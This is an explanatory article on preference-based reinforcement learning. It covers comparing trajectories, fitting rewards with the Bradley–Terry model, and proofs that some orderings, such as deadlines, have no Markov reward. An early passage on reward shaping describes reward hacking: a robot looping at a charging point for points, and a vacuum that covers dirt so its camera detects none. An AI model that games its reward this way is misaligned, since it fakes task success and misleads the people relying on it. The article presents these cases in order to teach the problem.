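# Preference-based reinforcement learning: specifying a task by comparing trajectories

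## What it means to set a task by comparing trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act over many steps when nobody has written down a numerical measure of success. A rater, usually a person, looks at two recordings of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to shape what the machine does. Researchers have applied the approach to simulated robots, video games and, in a reduced form, chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two terms overlap a good deal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider term, which also covers feedback such as corrections and written comments, and limits preference-based learning to relative judgements.

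### A small grid world

Reinforcement learning starts from an *agent*, the system that learns and acts, and an environment. At each step the agent observes a *state*, chooses an *action* and arrives in a new state. Take a robot on a floor five squares wide and four high:

```
P  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
S  .  X  .  G
```

The robot starts at S and should reach the goal, G. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves up, down, left and right. A move into the wall (#) or off the edge leaves it where it was. The direct route along the bottom row takes four moves but crosses X, a hazardous square that damages the robot without stopping it. The only other route goes over the top of the wall and takes ten moves. P, three moves from the start, is a subgoal, such as a charging point, where the robot is safe and of some use if it cannot reach G.

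A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. One run under a policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H). A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses a *reward function*, which assigns a number r to each step based only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward is called *Markov*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards (γ = 1 weights them all equally). The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

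### The trouble with writing the reward by hand

Suppose a designer gives +10 for reaching G, −1 for every move and −5 for entering X, with no discounting. The ten-move detour returns 10 − 10 = 0. The four-move shortcut returns 10 − 4 − 5 = 1, so the trained robot drives through the hazard. If the designer raises the penalty for X to 7, the shortcut returns −1 and the robot takes the detour. Then someone wants a faster robot and doubles the penalty for each move. The shortcut now returns −5 and the detour −10, so the robot goes through X again, even though nobody's view of the hazard has changed.

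Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe this sensitivity as a general problem: small changes in the relative size of rewards can produce very different behaviour, and the right exchange rate between objectives is often unknown. One might want to declare X forbidden at any price. But an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so designers pick some arbitrary finite number. (The survey's own example is a cancer-treatment problem in which the event to avoid is the patient's death.)

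Designers also add intermediate rewards as hints, because an untrained agent can learn little from a single reward at the end. Researchers call this reward shaping. If the penalty for each move is 1 again and the robot gets +3 whenever it enters P, each two-move loop off P and back nets one point. If runs also have no time limit, the best policy never leaves the area around the charging point. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return without doing the intended task. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets its reward when its camera detects no dirt, so it might cover the dirt up.

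A rater can say "the detour was better than the shortcut" without deciding how many extra moves are worth making to avoid a given amount of damage. Most methods still turn these judgments into numbers afterwards, and those numbers can be wrong in their own ways, so comparing trajectories removes some of the difficulty and shifts some of it to this later step.

### From verdicts to a policy

In practice, training is usually a loop. The agent runs under its current policy, which is random at first, and the system stores the trajectories. It selects pairs of whole trajectories or segments and shows them to a rater, who picks one of each pair; many interfaces also allow a tie or "cannot compare". A program then fits a score, usually a *learned reward* for each step, so that the preferred trajectories get higher totals. The fit most often uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference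 in totals into a probability of being chosen. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward, the updated policy produces new trajectories, and the raters compare those. Some methods skip the score and adjust the policy directly, and some go through the loop only once, on a fixed collection of trajectories.

Wirth and colleagues formalize this by keeping the states, actions, starting distribution, transition probabilities and discount factor of the usual reinforcement learning setting, and replacing the reward function with ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the rater prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂. They use a probability because raters make mistakes. The learner never observes ρ, only a finite list of preferences sampled from it.

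For a single verdict τ₁ ≻ τ₂, the aim is to find a policy π that maximises Pr_π(τ₁) − Pr_π(τ₂), where Pr_π(τ) is the probability that running π yields τ. With many verdicts, satisfying one can mean violating another, so the learner minimises a weighted sum of the disagreements. Wirth and colleagues remark that one might want verdicts about dangerous runs to weigh more, but every method they surveyed gave all verdicts equal weight. Using such a method for the robot means choosing, perhaps without noticing, to give verdicts about the hazard no extra weight.

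### What a comparison asks of the rater

To demonstrate the detour, somebody has to steer the robot along it, which is easy on twenty squares but close to hopeless for a swarm of small robots. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considers such swarms, where an expert can hardly design a reward or show the behaviour but can often still rank what the robots do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, also gets no feedback on anything new, because all its trajectories come from the expert, and it has trouble going beyond what the expert can do. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people do not always demonstrate what they want from a machine. Someone in a hurry might step across X and still want the robot to go round.

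A numerical score avoids the steering but needs a stable scale. A rater who has watched the robot bump into walls all morning may give a clumsy fifteen-move trip 8 out of 10, then give the same trip a 4 a week later, after seeing a better agent. In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges each trip against another one on the screen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

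A comparison between two runs gives at most one bit of information, and it doesn't record how much better the preferred run was. Scores can be converted into comparisons, but not the other way around. It is less clear how much of the extra detail in a score is reliable when a human assigns it. Wirth and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which mixing numerical and preference questions worked better than either alone, and they ask for more tests with human subjects. Limited data can also lead the fitting program to a false explanation. If every run that the rater liked happened to pass through the top right corner, the program may attribute the preference to the corner. Kaufmann and colleagues report this weakness, called causal confusion, as a known fault of rewards learned from pairwise choices.

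### Comparing actions, states or whole runs

A rater can compare actions or states instead of trajectories. Wirth and colleagues distinguish these three types of preference, which differ mostly in whether the rater or the algorithm does the hard part.

An action preference compares two actions in the same state. For example, a rater might be asked whether "up" is better than "right" at S. "Right" is the first move of the shortcut, but it is also the first move of a safe ten-move route that turns up the second column, so the rater has to assume something about the rest of the run to answer. If the rater knows the long-term outcome, the algorithm's job is simple, since taking the preferred action in every state gives the best policy. If the rater judges only the immediate effect, there is no good way to weigh a preference in one state against a preference in another.

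State preferences compare two situations, such as standing on P and standing on the square just left of X. From P, the goal is seven safe moves away. From the other square, it is three moves through the hazard or nine around it, so which situation is better again depends on what the robot will do next. Short-term state preferences also don't specify whether one visit to an excellent square is better than several visits to a fairly good one. The learner needs to know which actions lead to which states to turn state preferences into a policy.

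A rater comparing trajectories sees how things turned out, which arguably makes this the least demanding judgement. The rater can also judge how the agent reached the result. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a jerky and a straight movement towards the same goal. Two runs that finish on G have the same last state, even if only one of them went over X or one took longer. Trajectory preferences are also the most general form, because an action preference is a preference between two one-step trajectories from the same state, and state preferences can be converted into trajectory preferences with a little more work.

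The algorithm, rather than the rater, must work out which steps made run A better than run B. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. It is harder when the runs start in different states, because one may have won through a lucky start. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. In the same year Christiano and colleagues trained agents on segments that generally began in different states, and reported that the method still worked.

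### Where the idea came from

Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning at the same European machine learning conference in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) worked with rankings of actions and aimed to combine reinforcement learning with the existing field of preference learning. They derived the preferences from a known reward function, without interacting with an expert.

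The other paper, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), is closer to present practice. A robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A program learned to estimate a policy's quality from the ranking, and the robot used that estimate to find its next candidate. The expert only had to judge which policies were better. The program described each policy by the share of time the robot's sensors gave each type of reading, and scored it with a weighted sum of those shares.

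In one of their tests, the robot had to travel to the opposite corner of a four-by-four grid and stay there. The expert preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it earlier. The method needed about 30 demonstrations to find an optimal policy, while a rival that ignored the expert and only sought out novel behaviour needed about 20. In a larger maze, where the robot had 2,000 time steps to reach a target zone, the novelty-seeking rival did poorly. The method got there after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the robot had to show the expert every candidate instead of screening them with a learned estimate. These were simulations in which a fixed rule replaced the expert, so they measure how much the learner can get from the expert's verdicts, but not how well people supply them. Akrour and colleagues closed with a guess, which has held up well, that what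 an expert likes or dislikes may be a fragment of the trajectory.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's learner produced pairs of short runs from a common state, and an expert said which looked more like the desired behaviour. The runs lasted ten or twenty steps in three of the four test problems, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle-balancing task. The learner acquired the target behaviour in all four. But the test was about as favourable as one can set up, because the expert was again a program, which was given a hand-designed target policy and answered, with some noise, according to the same model that the learner assumed.

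In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people do the rating and replaced the hand-built features with a deep neural network, which extended the approach to Atari games and more complicated simulated robots. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) describes theirs as the first method to represent the score with a deep network.

### Long runs and single chatbot answers

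Most people know preference training from chatbots, where a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how much this setting simplifies the usual reinforcement learning problem. The prompt is the starting state, and the whole answer counts as one action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no next state, and the reward model gives the entire text a single score. Researchers call this kind of one-shot choice a bandit problem.

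A chatbot's answer can also be treated as a trajectory, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The environment then only appends each token to the text, so the only chance involved is the model's own sampling. In the robot example, the environment can also add chance. If the wheels sometimes slip, a policy that takes the detour may slide back onto X from the square beside the goal, while a policy that always stops at P gets there unharmed. A rater who sees only that pair will pick the run to P, even if the detour reaches G safely nineteen times out of twenty. That judgment is correct for the two trajectories but misleading about the policies that produced them, and it takes more comparisons to average out the bad luck.

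Control problems also differ from the single-answer setting in how credit is assigned. A run's score is usually assumed to be the sum of its step rewards, so the fitting program can spread credit over the steps that recur in preferred runs. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this can produce a reward that guides the agent during a run, which the single-answer setting does not directly provide.

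The two settings are becoming less distinct. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of language models in extended interactions, covers methods that apply preference training to whole conversations and to tasks in which a model acts over several turns. When a user replies or a tool returns a result between the model's turns, the model again has only partial control over the next state, and a rater comparing two such sessions faces the same problem as one comparing two runs of the robot.

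## Stating the task as an ordering: reach the goal safely within a step limit

A verdict such as "the detour was better than the shortcut" compares two runs. Comparing every possible run with every other would give a complete ordering, and most preference-based methods look for an ordinary reward function that puts the runs in the same order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that sometimes no such function exists. This can happen even with an everyday instruction that includes a deadline, and careful raters and unlimited data don't solve the problem.

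Abel and colleagues examined the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton and Michael Littman stated for reinforcement learning: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. Whether Alice can always write a reward that gets Bob to do the task depends on what counts as a task. In their analysis, Alice can define a task by naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories. Rankings of trajectories are closest to what raters produce.

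### Agreeing with every comparison on the list

A *trajectory ordering* is a partial order on the trajectories of a fixed length N that begin at a fixed start state s₀, so the designer may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function R(s, a) *realizes* the ordering if G(τ₁) > G(τ₂) whenever τ₁ ranks above τ₂, and G(τ₁) = G(τ₂) whenever the two are tied, where G(τ) is the discounted return of τ. An unranked pair puts no condition on the reward, so declaring a tie is much more restrictive than leaving the pair unranked.

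Ranking the bad runs is useful even though one usually only wants the agent to do the best thing. Abel and colleagues point out that a task defined by its best behaviour alone doesn't distinguish driving straight into a fire from standing still at the start. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason for ranking policies: training often stops short of the best policy, and an objective that ranks the others correctly is then more likely to push the agent in a useful direction.

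Abel and colleagues illustrate what an ordering of trajectories can convey with the instruction to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach the subgoal in under twenty. They don't check whether a reward can realize this ordering. They use a much smaller example to prove that there are orderings no reward can realize.

### Press each button once

Suppose an environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Either action moves the agent from s₀ to s₁, where it acts once more. The task is to use each action once, in either order, so the ordering ranks the two runs that do this above the other two possible runs, which repeat an action.

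```
good:  R(s0,a1) + γR(s1,a2)      R(s0,a2) + γR(s1,a1)
bad:   R(s0,a1) + γR(s1,a1)      R(s0,a2) + γR(s1,a2)
```

The two good returns have the same sum as the two bad ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. But if each good run had a higher return than each bad run, the good sum would be larger. So no choice of R produces this ordering. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, since γ multiplies the same two terms in both sums.

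The right second press depends on the first, but a Markov reward for the second press can't. A summary for general readers under the same title, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), gives a more visual example, in which the acceptable policies are those that go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, expresses the matching policy task for the two-state environment by using two rewards and setting a minimum for each. A designer can use the same method to keep safety as a separate limit.

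### A program that finds a reward or reports that none exists

Whether a given ordering is realizable turns out to be easy to decide, at least on paper. The return of a known trajectory is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that come from the discount factor. "τ₁ above τ₂" is therefore a linear inequality in those unknowns, and a tie is a linear equation. A linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear conditions, can handle all of them at once:

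```
maximise    ε
subject to  G(τ1) ≥ G(τ2) + ε    for every ranked pair, τ1 above τ2
            G(τ1) = G(τ2)        for every tied pair
```

The extra variable ε is the margin by which the better run's return must exceed the worse run's. Without it, a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy the constraints. The rewards also need an upper and lower bound, because otherwise doubling them all would double ε. If the best ε is positive, the program outputs the rewards that achieve it. If not, no Markov reward realizes the ordering.

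Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the input. But the input includes the list of comparisons, which can be far too long to write out. A robot with four moves and the option to wait has 5³⁰ possible action sequences of thirty steps, nearly a billion trillion. The program is more useful for examining a handful of suspicious comparisons, because if a few of them already contradict each other, adding the rest can't resolve the contradiction.

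The efficiency result also depends on letting rewards take any value. If every reward must come from a small set such as {0, 1}, the corresponding problem for rankings of policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a task has no reward that expresses it, but only for tasks given as sets of acceptable policies, not as trajectory orderings. At each setting they drew 200 random sets in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and ran the corresponding program on them. In nearly every setting some sets had no reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. In a second experiment, a learning agent on a small grid with a fire square quickly found an acceptable policy using a reward the program had produced. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different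 policies. The team expect their findings to carry over to trajectory orderings "with little complication". That is plausible, but random sets of policies in a four-state environment are a poor guide to how often the tasks people actually ask for have no reward. Working through the instruction with the deadlines is a better check.

### The instruction as three tiers

Written as an ordering, the instruction sorts runs into three tiers:

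1. The run reaches the goal in at most 29 steps and never enters a hazard.
2. The run misses the top tier but reaches the subgoal in at most 19 steps.
3. Anything else, such as a late arrival, an unsafe trip to the goal, or no arrival.

Every run in a higher tier beats every run in a lower one, and runs within a tier stay unranked.

Turning the sentence into this list requires several decisions. "Safely" clearly applies to the goal, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the subgoal or whether "failing that" means any way of getting there will do. The tiers above allow any route to the subgoal, though a designer who cares about the robot probably wants a safe one. The sentence also doesn't specify whether arriving in 21 steps is better than arriving in 28, whether an unsafe trip to the goal is worse than a safe one that takes 31 steps, or whether two trips through a hazard are worse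 than one.

Even ranking the goal above the subgoal is an interpretation, since "or" could mean that the two outcomes are equally acceptable. Some of these seemingly minor choices determine whether a reward function exists.

### Working the step limit by hand

The next example leaves out hazards for now and uses a larger floor than the one with twenty squares. The goal is 20 steps from the start and the subgoal is 10, on separate routes. The robot may wait at the start for any number of steps, and the run ends when it reaches either place. To fit the fixed length N, a finished run can stay in a final state that gives zero reward. After nine waits the robot can still reach the goal on time, at step 29, or the subgoal on time, at step 19, but a tenth wait would make it late for either one.

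A Markov reward has to pay the same amount for every wait, since the state, the action and the next state are the same each time. Call that amount w, and let the shortest routes to the goal and the subgoal earn g and h in total, without discounting. After k waits, a run to the goal returns g + kw and a run to the subgoal returns h + kw. Three of the comparisons in the ordering then read:

```
on-time subgoal above late subgoal:     h + 9w > h + 10w    so  w < 0
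on-time goal above quickest subgoal:    g + 9w > h
on-time subgoal above late goal:        h + 9w > g + 10w    so  h > g + w
```

The two comparisons between goal and subgoal together give g + 9w > h > g + w, so w must be positive. But w must be negative for a late subgoal to rank below an on-time one. No values of g, h and w satisfy all three comparisons, so no Markov reward realizes the instruction on this floor.

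The linear program gives the same result. With a margin ε added to each inequality, eight copies of the subgoal-against-subgoal inequality plus one copy of each of the others sum to 0 ≥ 10ε, so the largest possible margin is zero.

The contradiction is that one wait would have to reduce a run's total reward by more than nine waits do, even though every wait reduces it by the same amount. A run that reaches the goal after nine waits must still have more total reward than the best subgoal run. With one more wait, it must have less than a subgoal run that has also waited nine times.

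Discounting doesn't solve the problem either. Let G be how much more the goal route returns than waiting forever, and let H be the same difference for the subgoal route. Each wait at the start multiplies a route's advantage by the discount factor γ. The three comparisons become H > 0, γ⁹G > H and H > γG, which together require γ⁹ > γ, and this is false for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Small changes to the instruction remove the problem. If the subgoal's limit is so tight that only the ten-step route meets it, a penalty of 1 per wait and h = g − 9.5 works. If the goal and the subgoal are equally acceptable, the same penalty works with g = h, because every on-time run loses at most 9 and every late run loses at least 10. This second solution requires leaving the acceptable runs unranked. If the designer declares them all tied, a run with three waits must have the same return as a run with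 none, so the penalty w must be 0, and late runs then score as well as on-time ones.

### A reward that works by 0.05

The proof assumed that nothing happens after arrival. Suppose instead that the recording always lasts 40 steps and the robot stays wherever it arrives. Each step spent waiting at the start gives a reward of 0, and each step after arrival gives 1 at the goal or 0.1 at the subgoal. Each step of waiting then leaves one less step after arrival, so it lowers the total reward by 1 if the robot is going to the goal and by 0.1 if it is going to the subgoal.

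Let g and h now include these later payments, for a robot that sets off at once. Arriving at the goal at step 20 leaves 20 paid steps, so g = 20. Choose h = g − 9.05 = 10.95, which is 3 from the 30 paid steps at the subgoal and a one-off 7.95 for getting there. The runs closest to a tier boundary then come out as follows, with a reward that uses a clock alongside for comparison:

| Run | Arrival step | On time? | Return without a clock | Return with a clock |
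|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal after 9 waits | 29 | yes | 11.00 | 2 |
| Subgoal at once | 10 | yes | 10.95 | 1 |
| Subgoal after 9 waits | 19 | yes | 10.05 | 1 |
| Goal after 10 waits | 30 | no | 10.00 | 0 |
| Subgoal after 10 waits | 20 | no | 9.95 | 0 |

So a Markov reward can represent this ordering, but with a margin of only 0.05 on returns of about 10. An error of one percent in a learned reward can erase that margin. Better tuning can raise it to at most 1/11, or about 0.09, if the reward for a step at the goal stays 1 higher than the reward for a wait.

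The solution also depends on the floor plan. If the subgoal were one step closer, the quickest run to it would return 11.05, more than a goal run that arrives at step 29, and someone would have to redo the calculation. Abel and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, that a task can be realizable in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

This works because the recording always stops at step 40, so the number of rewarded steps shows when the robot arrived. If the rewards instead continue forever with discounting, G and H can absorb them and the earlier proof applies again.

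### Adding the step count to the state

It is much simpler to make the reward depend directly on the step count. The state is then the robot's square together with the number of steps taken so far. The reward is 2 for arriving at the goal by step 29, 1 for arriving at the subgoal by step 19, −3 for each entry into a hazard, and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov in the enlarged state, and it gives the last column of the table. The smallest gap between tiers is 1, and moving the subgoal does not change it.

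With hazards restored, a safe trip to the goal within the step limit returns 2. With a penalty of 3, the same trip through one hazard returns −1, less than the 1 for safely reaching a subgoal or the 0 for doing nothing. Any penalty above 1 would rank an unsafe goal run below a safe subgoal run. A penalty of 3 also makes damaging the robot worse than staying put, which was not part of the instruction.

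These numbers work on the strict reading, in which the subgoal route must also be safe. They fail on the lenient reading, because an on-time subgoal run through one hazard returns −2 and ranks below a late run. Changing the penalty can't fix this. Suppose a clean path and a path through the hazard reach the same square in the same number of steps, and the robot can still reach either the goal or the subgoal on time. After the clean path, continuing to the goal must return more. After the hazardous path, continuing to the subgoal must return more, because the trip to the goal is no longer safe. But a reward based only on square and step count gives each continuation the same return in both cases. As in the two-button problem, the reward needs more memory, in this case one bit that records whether the robot has entered a hazard.

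Adding this memory increases the number of states. The counter has 31 values (0 to 29, and "30 or more"), so a floor with 200 squares becomes a problem with 6,200 states, or 12,400 with the hazard bit. That is still far fewer than if each state contained the whole history.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the least memory needed from the preferences themselves. Two histories can share a memory value if they end in the same physical state, if they are equally good whatever plan follows, and if this remains true after any common next step. At the start square of the 20-and-10 floor, the counts 0 to 9 need separate values, because for each count some plan is on time from it and late from the next. From the tenth wait on, both deadlines are out of reach and all counts can share one value, so eleven values are enough there. Haskell's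 theory concerns consumption over time and needs a complete ranking, so it fits the robot only once the designer has declared the runs within each tier to be tied.

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning have automated this step. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early planning paper, presents an algorithm that converts a decision problem with history-based rewards, written in a suitable notation, into an equivalent one with Markov rewards. More recent work often uses reward machines, small finite-state machines whose state is updated during a run and determines which reward applies. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, the machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard algorithms can run unchanged. For the step limit, the machine would be a chain of states, advancing by one state at every step.

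The agent needs to know the time as well as the reward. Suppose the goal is 25 steps away and the subgoal is still 10 steps away. A robot delayed at the start by up to four steps should still head for the goal, but after a delay of five to nine steps it can reach only the subgoal in time. The right move from the same square depends on how many steps have passed, so a policy that maps squares to moves can't choose correctly in both cases. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the general problem: an agent that can't observe the time can't distinguish states that differ only in the time remaining. The paper recommends adding the remaining time to the agent's observations, and remarks that the field had largely overlooked this.

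### What the ordering leaves to the numbers

So far, the robot's choices have fully determined its run. Once the wheels can slip, each choice leads to a probability distribution over runs, and an ordering of individual runs is no longer enough to determine what the robot should do.

Suppose an attempt at the goal always arrives on time but enters a hazard once with probability p. With rewards of 2 for the goal, 1 for the subgoal and −3 for a hazard, the attempt's expected return is 2 − 3p, which is higher than that of reaching the subgoal with certainty when p is below one third. If the rewards are instead 20, 1 and −30, the three tiers stay in the same order, but the robot will accept a hazard probability of up to 63 percent. Both sets of rewards fit the instruction, and the ordering gives no basis for choosing between the levels of risk they lead to.

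In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) doubt that people can answer many questions like whether a 5 percent better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8 percent higher chance of hitting an obstacle, so they rank only the clear cases. One policy beats another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two. A policy is acceptable if no other policy beats it.

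Rewards that seem sensible often fail even that modest standard. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards for a small grid world, all of which ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5 percent of them, the resulting policy was worse than some other policy on the clear-cut criterion. When goal and obstacle states are final, it is enough to set the obstacle's reward below what the agent would collect by wandering among ordinary squares forever, and the goal's reward above it. Their method works with ordinary Markov rewards, even with subgoals, because it only favors reaching the goal sooner and sets no deadline. A designer who can accept "the sooner the better" instead of "under thirty steps" may therefore not need to track the number of steps taken.

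### Rewards for the whole history

Another response to the counterexamples is to drop the Markov condition and let the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. It then becomes almost trivial to express a task. Give each partial run h a score u(h), and pay for a new step t the change it causes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the run extended by that step. The payments over a whole run add up to its final score minus its initial one, so any ordering that fits a score also fits a reward of this kind. For the step limit, u stays at 0 until the robot arrives and then takes the value of the tier.

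Abel and colleagues give two reasons not to settle for a reward that depends on history. First, the number of histories grows rapidly with their length, so it is unclear whether an agent can learn from such a reward. Second, if the reward depends on history, it raises the question of whether the state should change too, which leads back to the step counter. A learned reward model can also keep its own memory of the run, but it then has to learn what to remember.

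Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which preferences a Markov reward can capture. They consider preferences over histories of any finite length, and over lotteries between histories, and prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. With the fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference, the score of a history that begins with step t always has the form

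u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

so the first step adds a fixed reward and rescales whatever follows. The discount γ(t) may differ from one kind of step to another, which allows more than the single discount factor used above.

One consequence is easy to test by hand: putting the same step in front of two histories must never reverse the preference between them. The step limit breaks this rule. Nine waits and then the goal (29 steps) is better than going to the subgoal at once (10 steps). Add one wait to the front of each, and the goal run arrives late, at step 30, while the subgoal run arrives in good time, at step 11. The preference flips. So even a reward with a separate discount for every kind of step fails. (The 40-step solution escapes because an extra wait would produce a 41-step recording, which the ordering doesn't cover.)

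Bowling and colleagues apply the same analysis to the two-button task. The better second press is a₂ if the first was a₁, and a₁ if the first was a₂. The first press therefore changes the ranking of what follows, which the fifth axiom rules out. They treat another of the original counterexamples differently because it ranks two policies that differ only in a state the agent never visits. Those policies produce identical runs, so on their account neither is preferable, and comparing runs could not distinguish the policies either.

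The problems with the two-button task and the step limit are better explained by an incomplete description of the state than by irrational preferences that no reward should be expected to capture. It seems hard to call a deadline irrational when it is such an ordinary wish. Bowling and colleagues allow for this reading. They let the designer observe more than the agent does, and suggest attaching a finite-state machine to the environment so that the fifth axiom only has to hold for the enlarged state. Once the state includes the step count, "wait at step 3" and "wait at step 9" are different, and the reversal disappears.

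The hypothesis then holds in a weaker form, that some reward exists for the task provided somebody has worked out what the state must contain. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) includes a table of eleven ways to write down a goal, and it marks only temporal logic and reward-producing programs, not plain Markov reward, as able to express time. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms by the policy rankings each can express, and they suspect that none of the most expressive ones is practical to optimise in general.

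### Why more comparisons don't help

In much of the early work, the reward model maps a single transition to a number. Subramani and colleagues point out that researchers who use this design, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, implicitly assume that a Markov reward can express the task. For the step limit, this assumption holds only if the transition includes the step count.

Suppose raters label a million pairs from the 20-and-10 floor without error, with runs that end on arrival, and a program then fits a reward that depends only on the robot's square and move. Every reward it could choose gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong. With w = −1 and h = g − 9.5, for instance, a subgoal run that waits once and arrives at step 11 returns g − 10.5, while a goal run that arrives late, at step 30, returns g − 10, so the reward wrongly ranks the late run higher. More labels would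 only reduce the uncertainty in the fitted compromise.

On that floor the error may do no harm, because the run that goes straight to the goal still has the highest return and a well-trained robot will take it. The error does harm when the second tier matters. Suppose the goal is 25 steps away and the robot is delayed by six steps at the start. It should then settle for the subgoal. But if the reward leaves out the step count, the choice still depends only on whether g is greater than h, as it did at step 0. Since g must be greater than h for an on-time goal run to rank above a quick subgoal run, the robot heads for the goal and arrives at step 31, after the limit.

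A shortage of data and a missing input can be hard to tell apart at first, since both cause wrong predictions on comparisons that the program hasn't seen. As labels are added, errors from scarce data shrink, while errors from a missing step count level off and cluster around the deadlines, where runs that look almost the same fall into different tiers. Adding the step count to the reward model's input takes little work, so if the errors follow this second pattern, it is worth trying before paying for more comparisons.

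## Modelling how a rater chooses and fitting a reward

Even with the right inputs, a program needs an assumption about how a rater chooses before it can learn from the choices. A rater who picks the safe run over the fast one may care a great deal about hazards, may only slightly prefer the safe run, or may have pressed the wrong key. A preference model accounts for all of these cases with one formula that turns a reward function into a probability for each possible choice. Fitting a reward then means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

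### From two scores to a probability

Give each run or segment σ a score f(σ) for how much the rater likes it, and suppose that the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. The two chances must add up to 1, so

```
P(σ1 ≻ σ2) = exp f(σ1) / (exp f(σ1) + exp f(σ2))
           = 1 / (1 + exp(f(σ2) − f(σ1)))
           = logistic(f(σ1) − f(σ2))
```

where the second line divides top and bottom by exp f(σ1). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

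If a run gets 10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step and 2 for each entry into a hazard, a safe run of 28 steps scores 10 − 2.8 = 7.2. A run of 18 steps through one hazard scores 10 − 1.8 − 2 = 6.2. The difference is 1, so under the model a rater picks the safe run with probability 0.73, and about 27 raters in 100 would pick the other one.

To fit the weights, a program multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded answers and looks for the weights that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a sum to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

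```
loss = − Σ [ μ1 log P(σ1 ≻ σ2) + μ2 log P(σ2 ≻ σ1) ]
```

The label (μ1, μ2) is (1, 0) if the rater picked σ1 and (0, 1) if the rater picked σ2. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater picks the safe run and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater picks the hazardous run. A model that always gave each run a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 either way. The problem is then ordinary binary classification, and *Preference Comparisons*, a documentation page for the open-source library imitation, describes it that way.

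If every rater picks the safe run, a hazard penalty of 5 fits better than one of 2, because the reward difference rises to 4 and the loss falls to 0.02. Larger penalties keep fitting better unless some raters pick the other run. If 73 raters in 100 pick the safe run, the best-fitting difference is 1, and if 90 do, it is 2.2. The model therefore infers how strongly people prefer a run only from how often they disagree, with each other or with their own earlier choices.

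Some researchers multiply the difference by a factor β that represents how reliable the rater is, as in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026). Doubling β changes the probabilities in the same way as doubling every reward, so researchers often fix β at 1 and let the scale of the rewards account for reliability.

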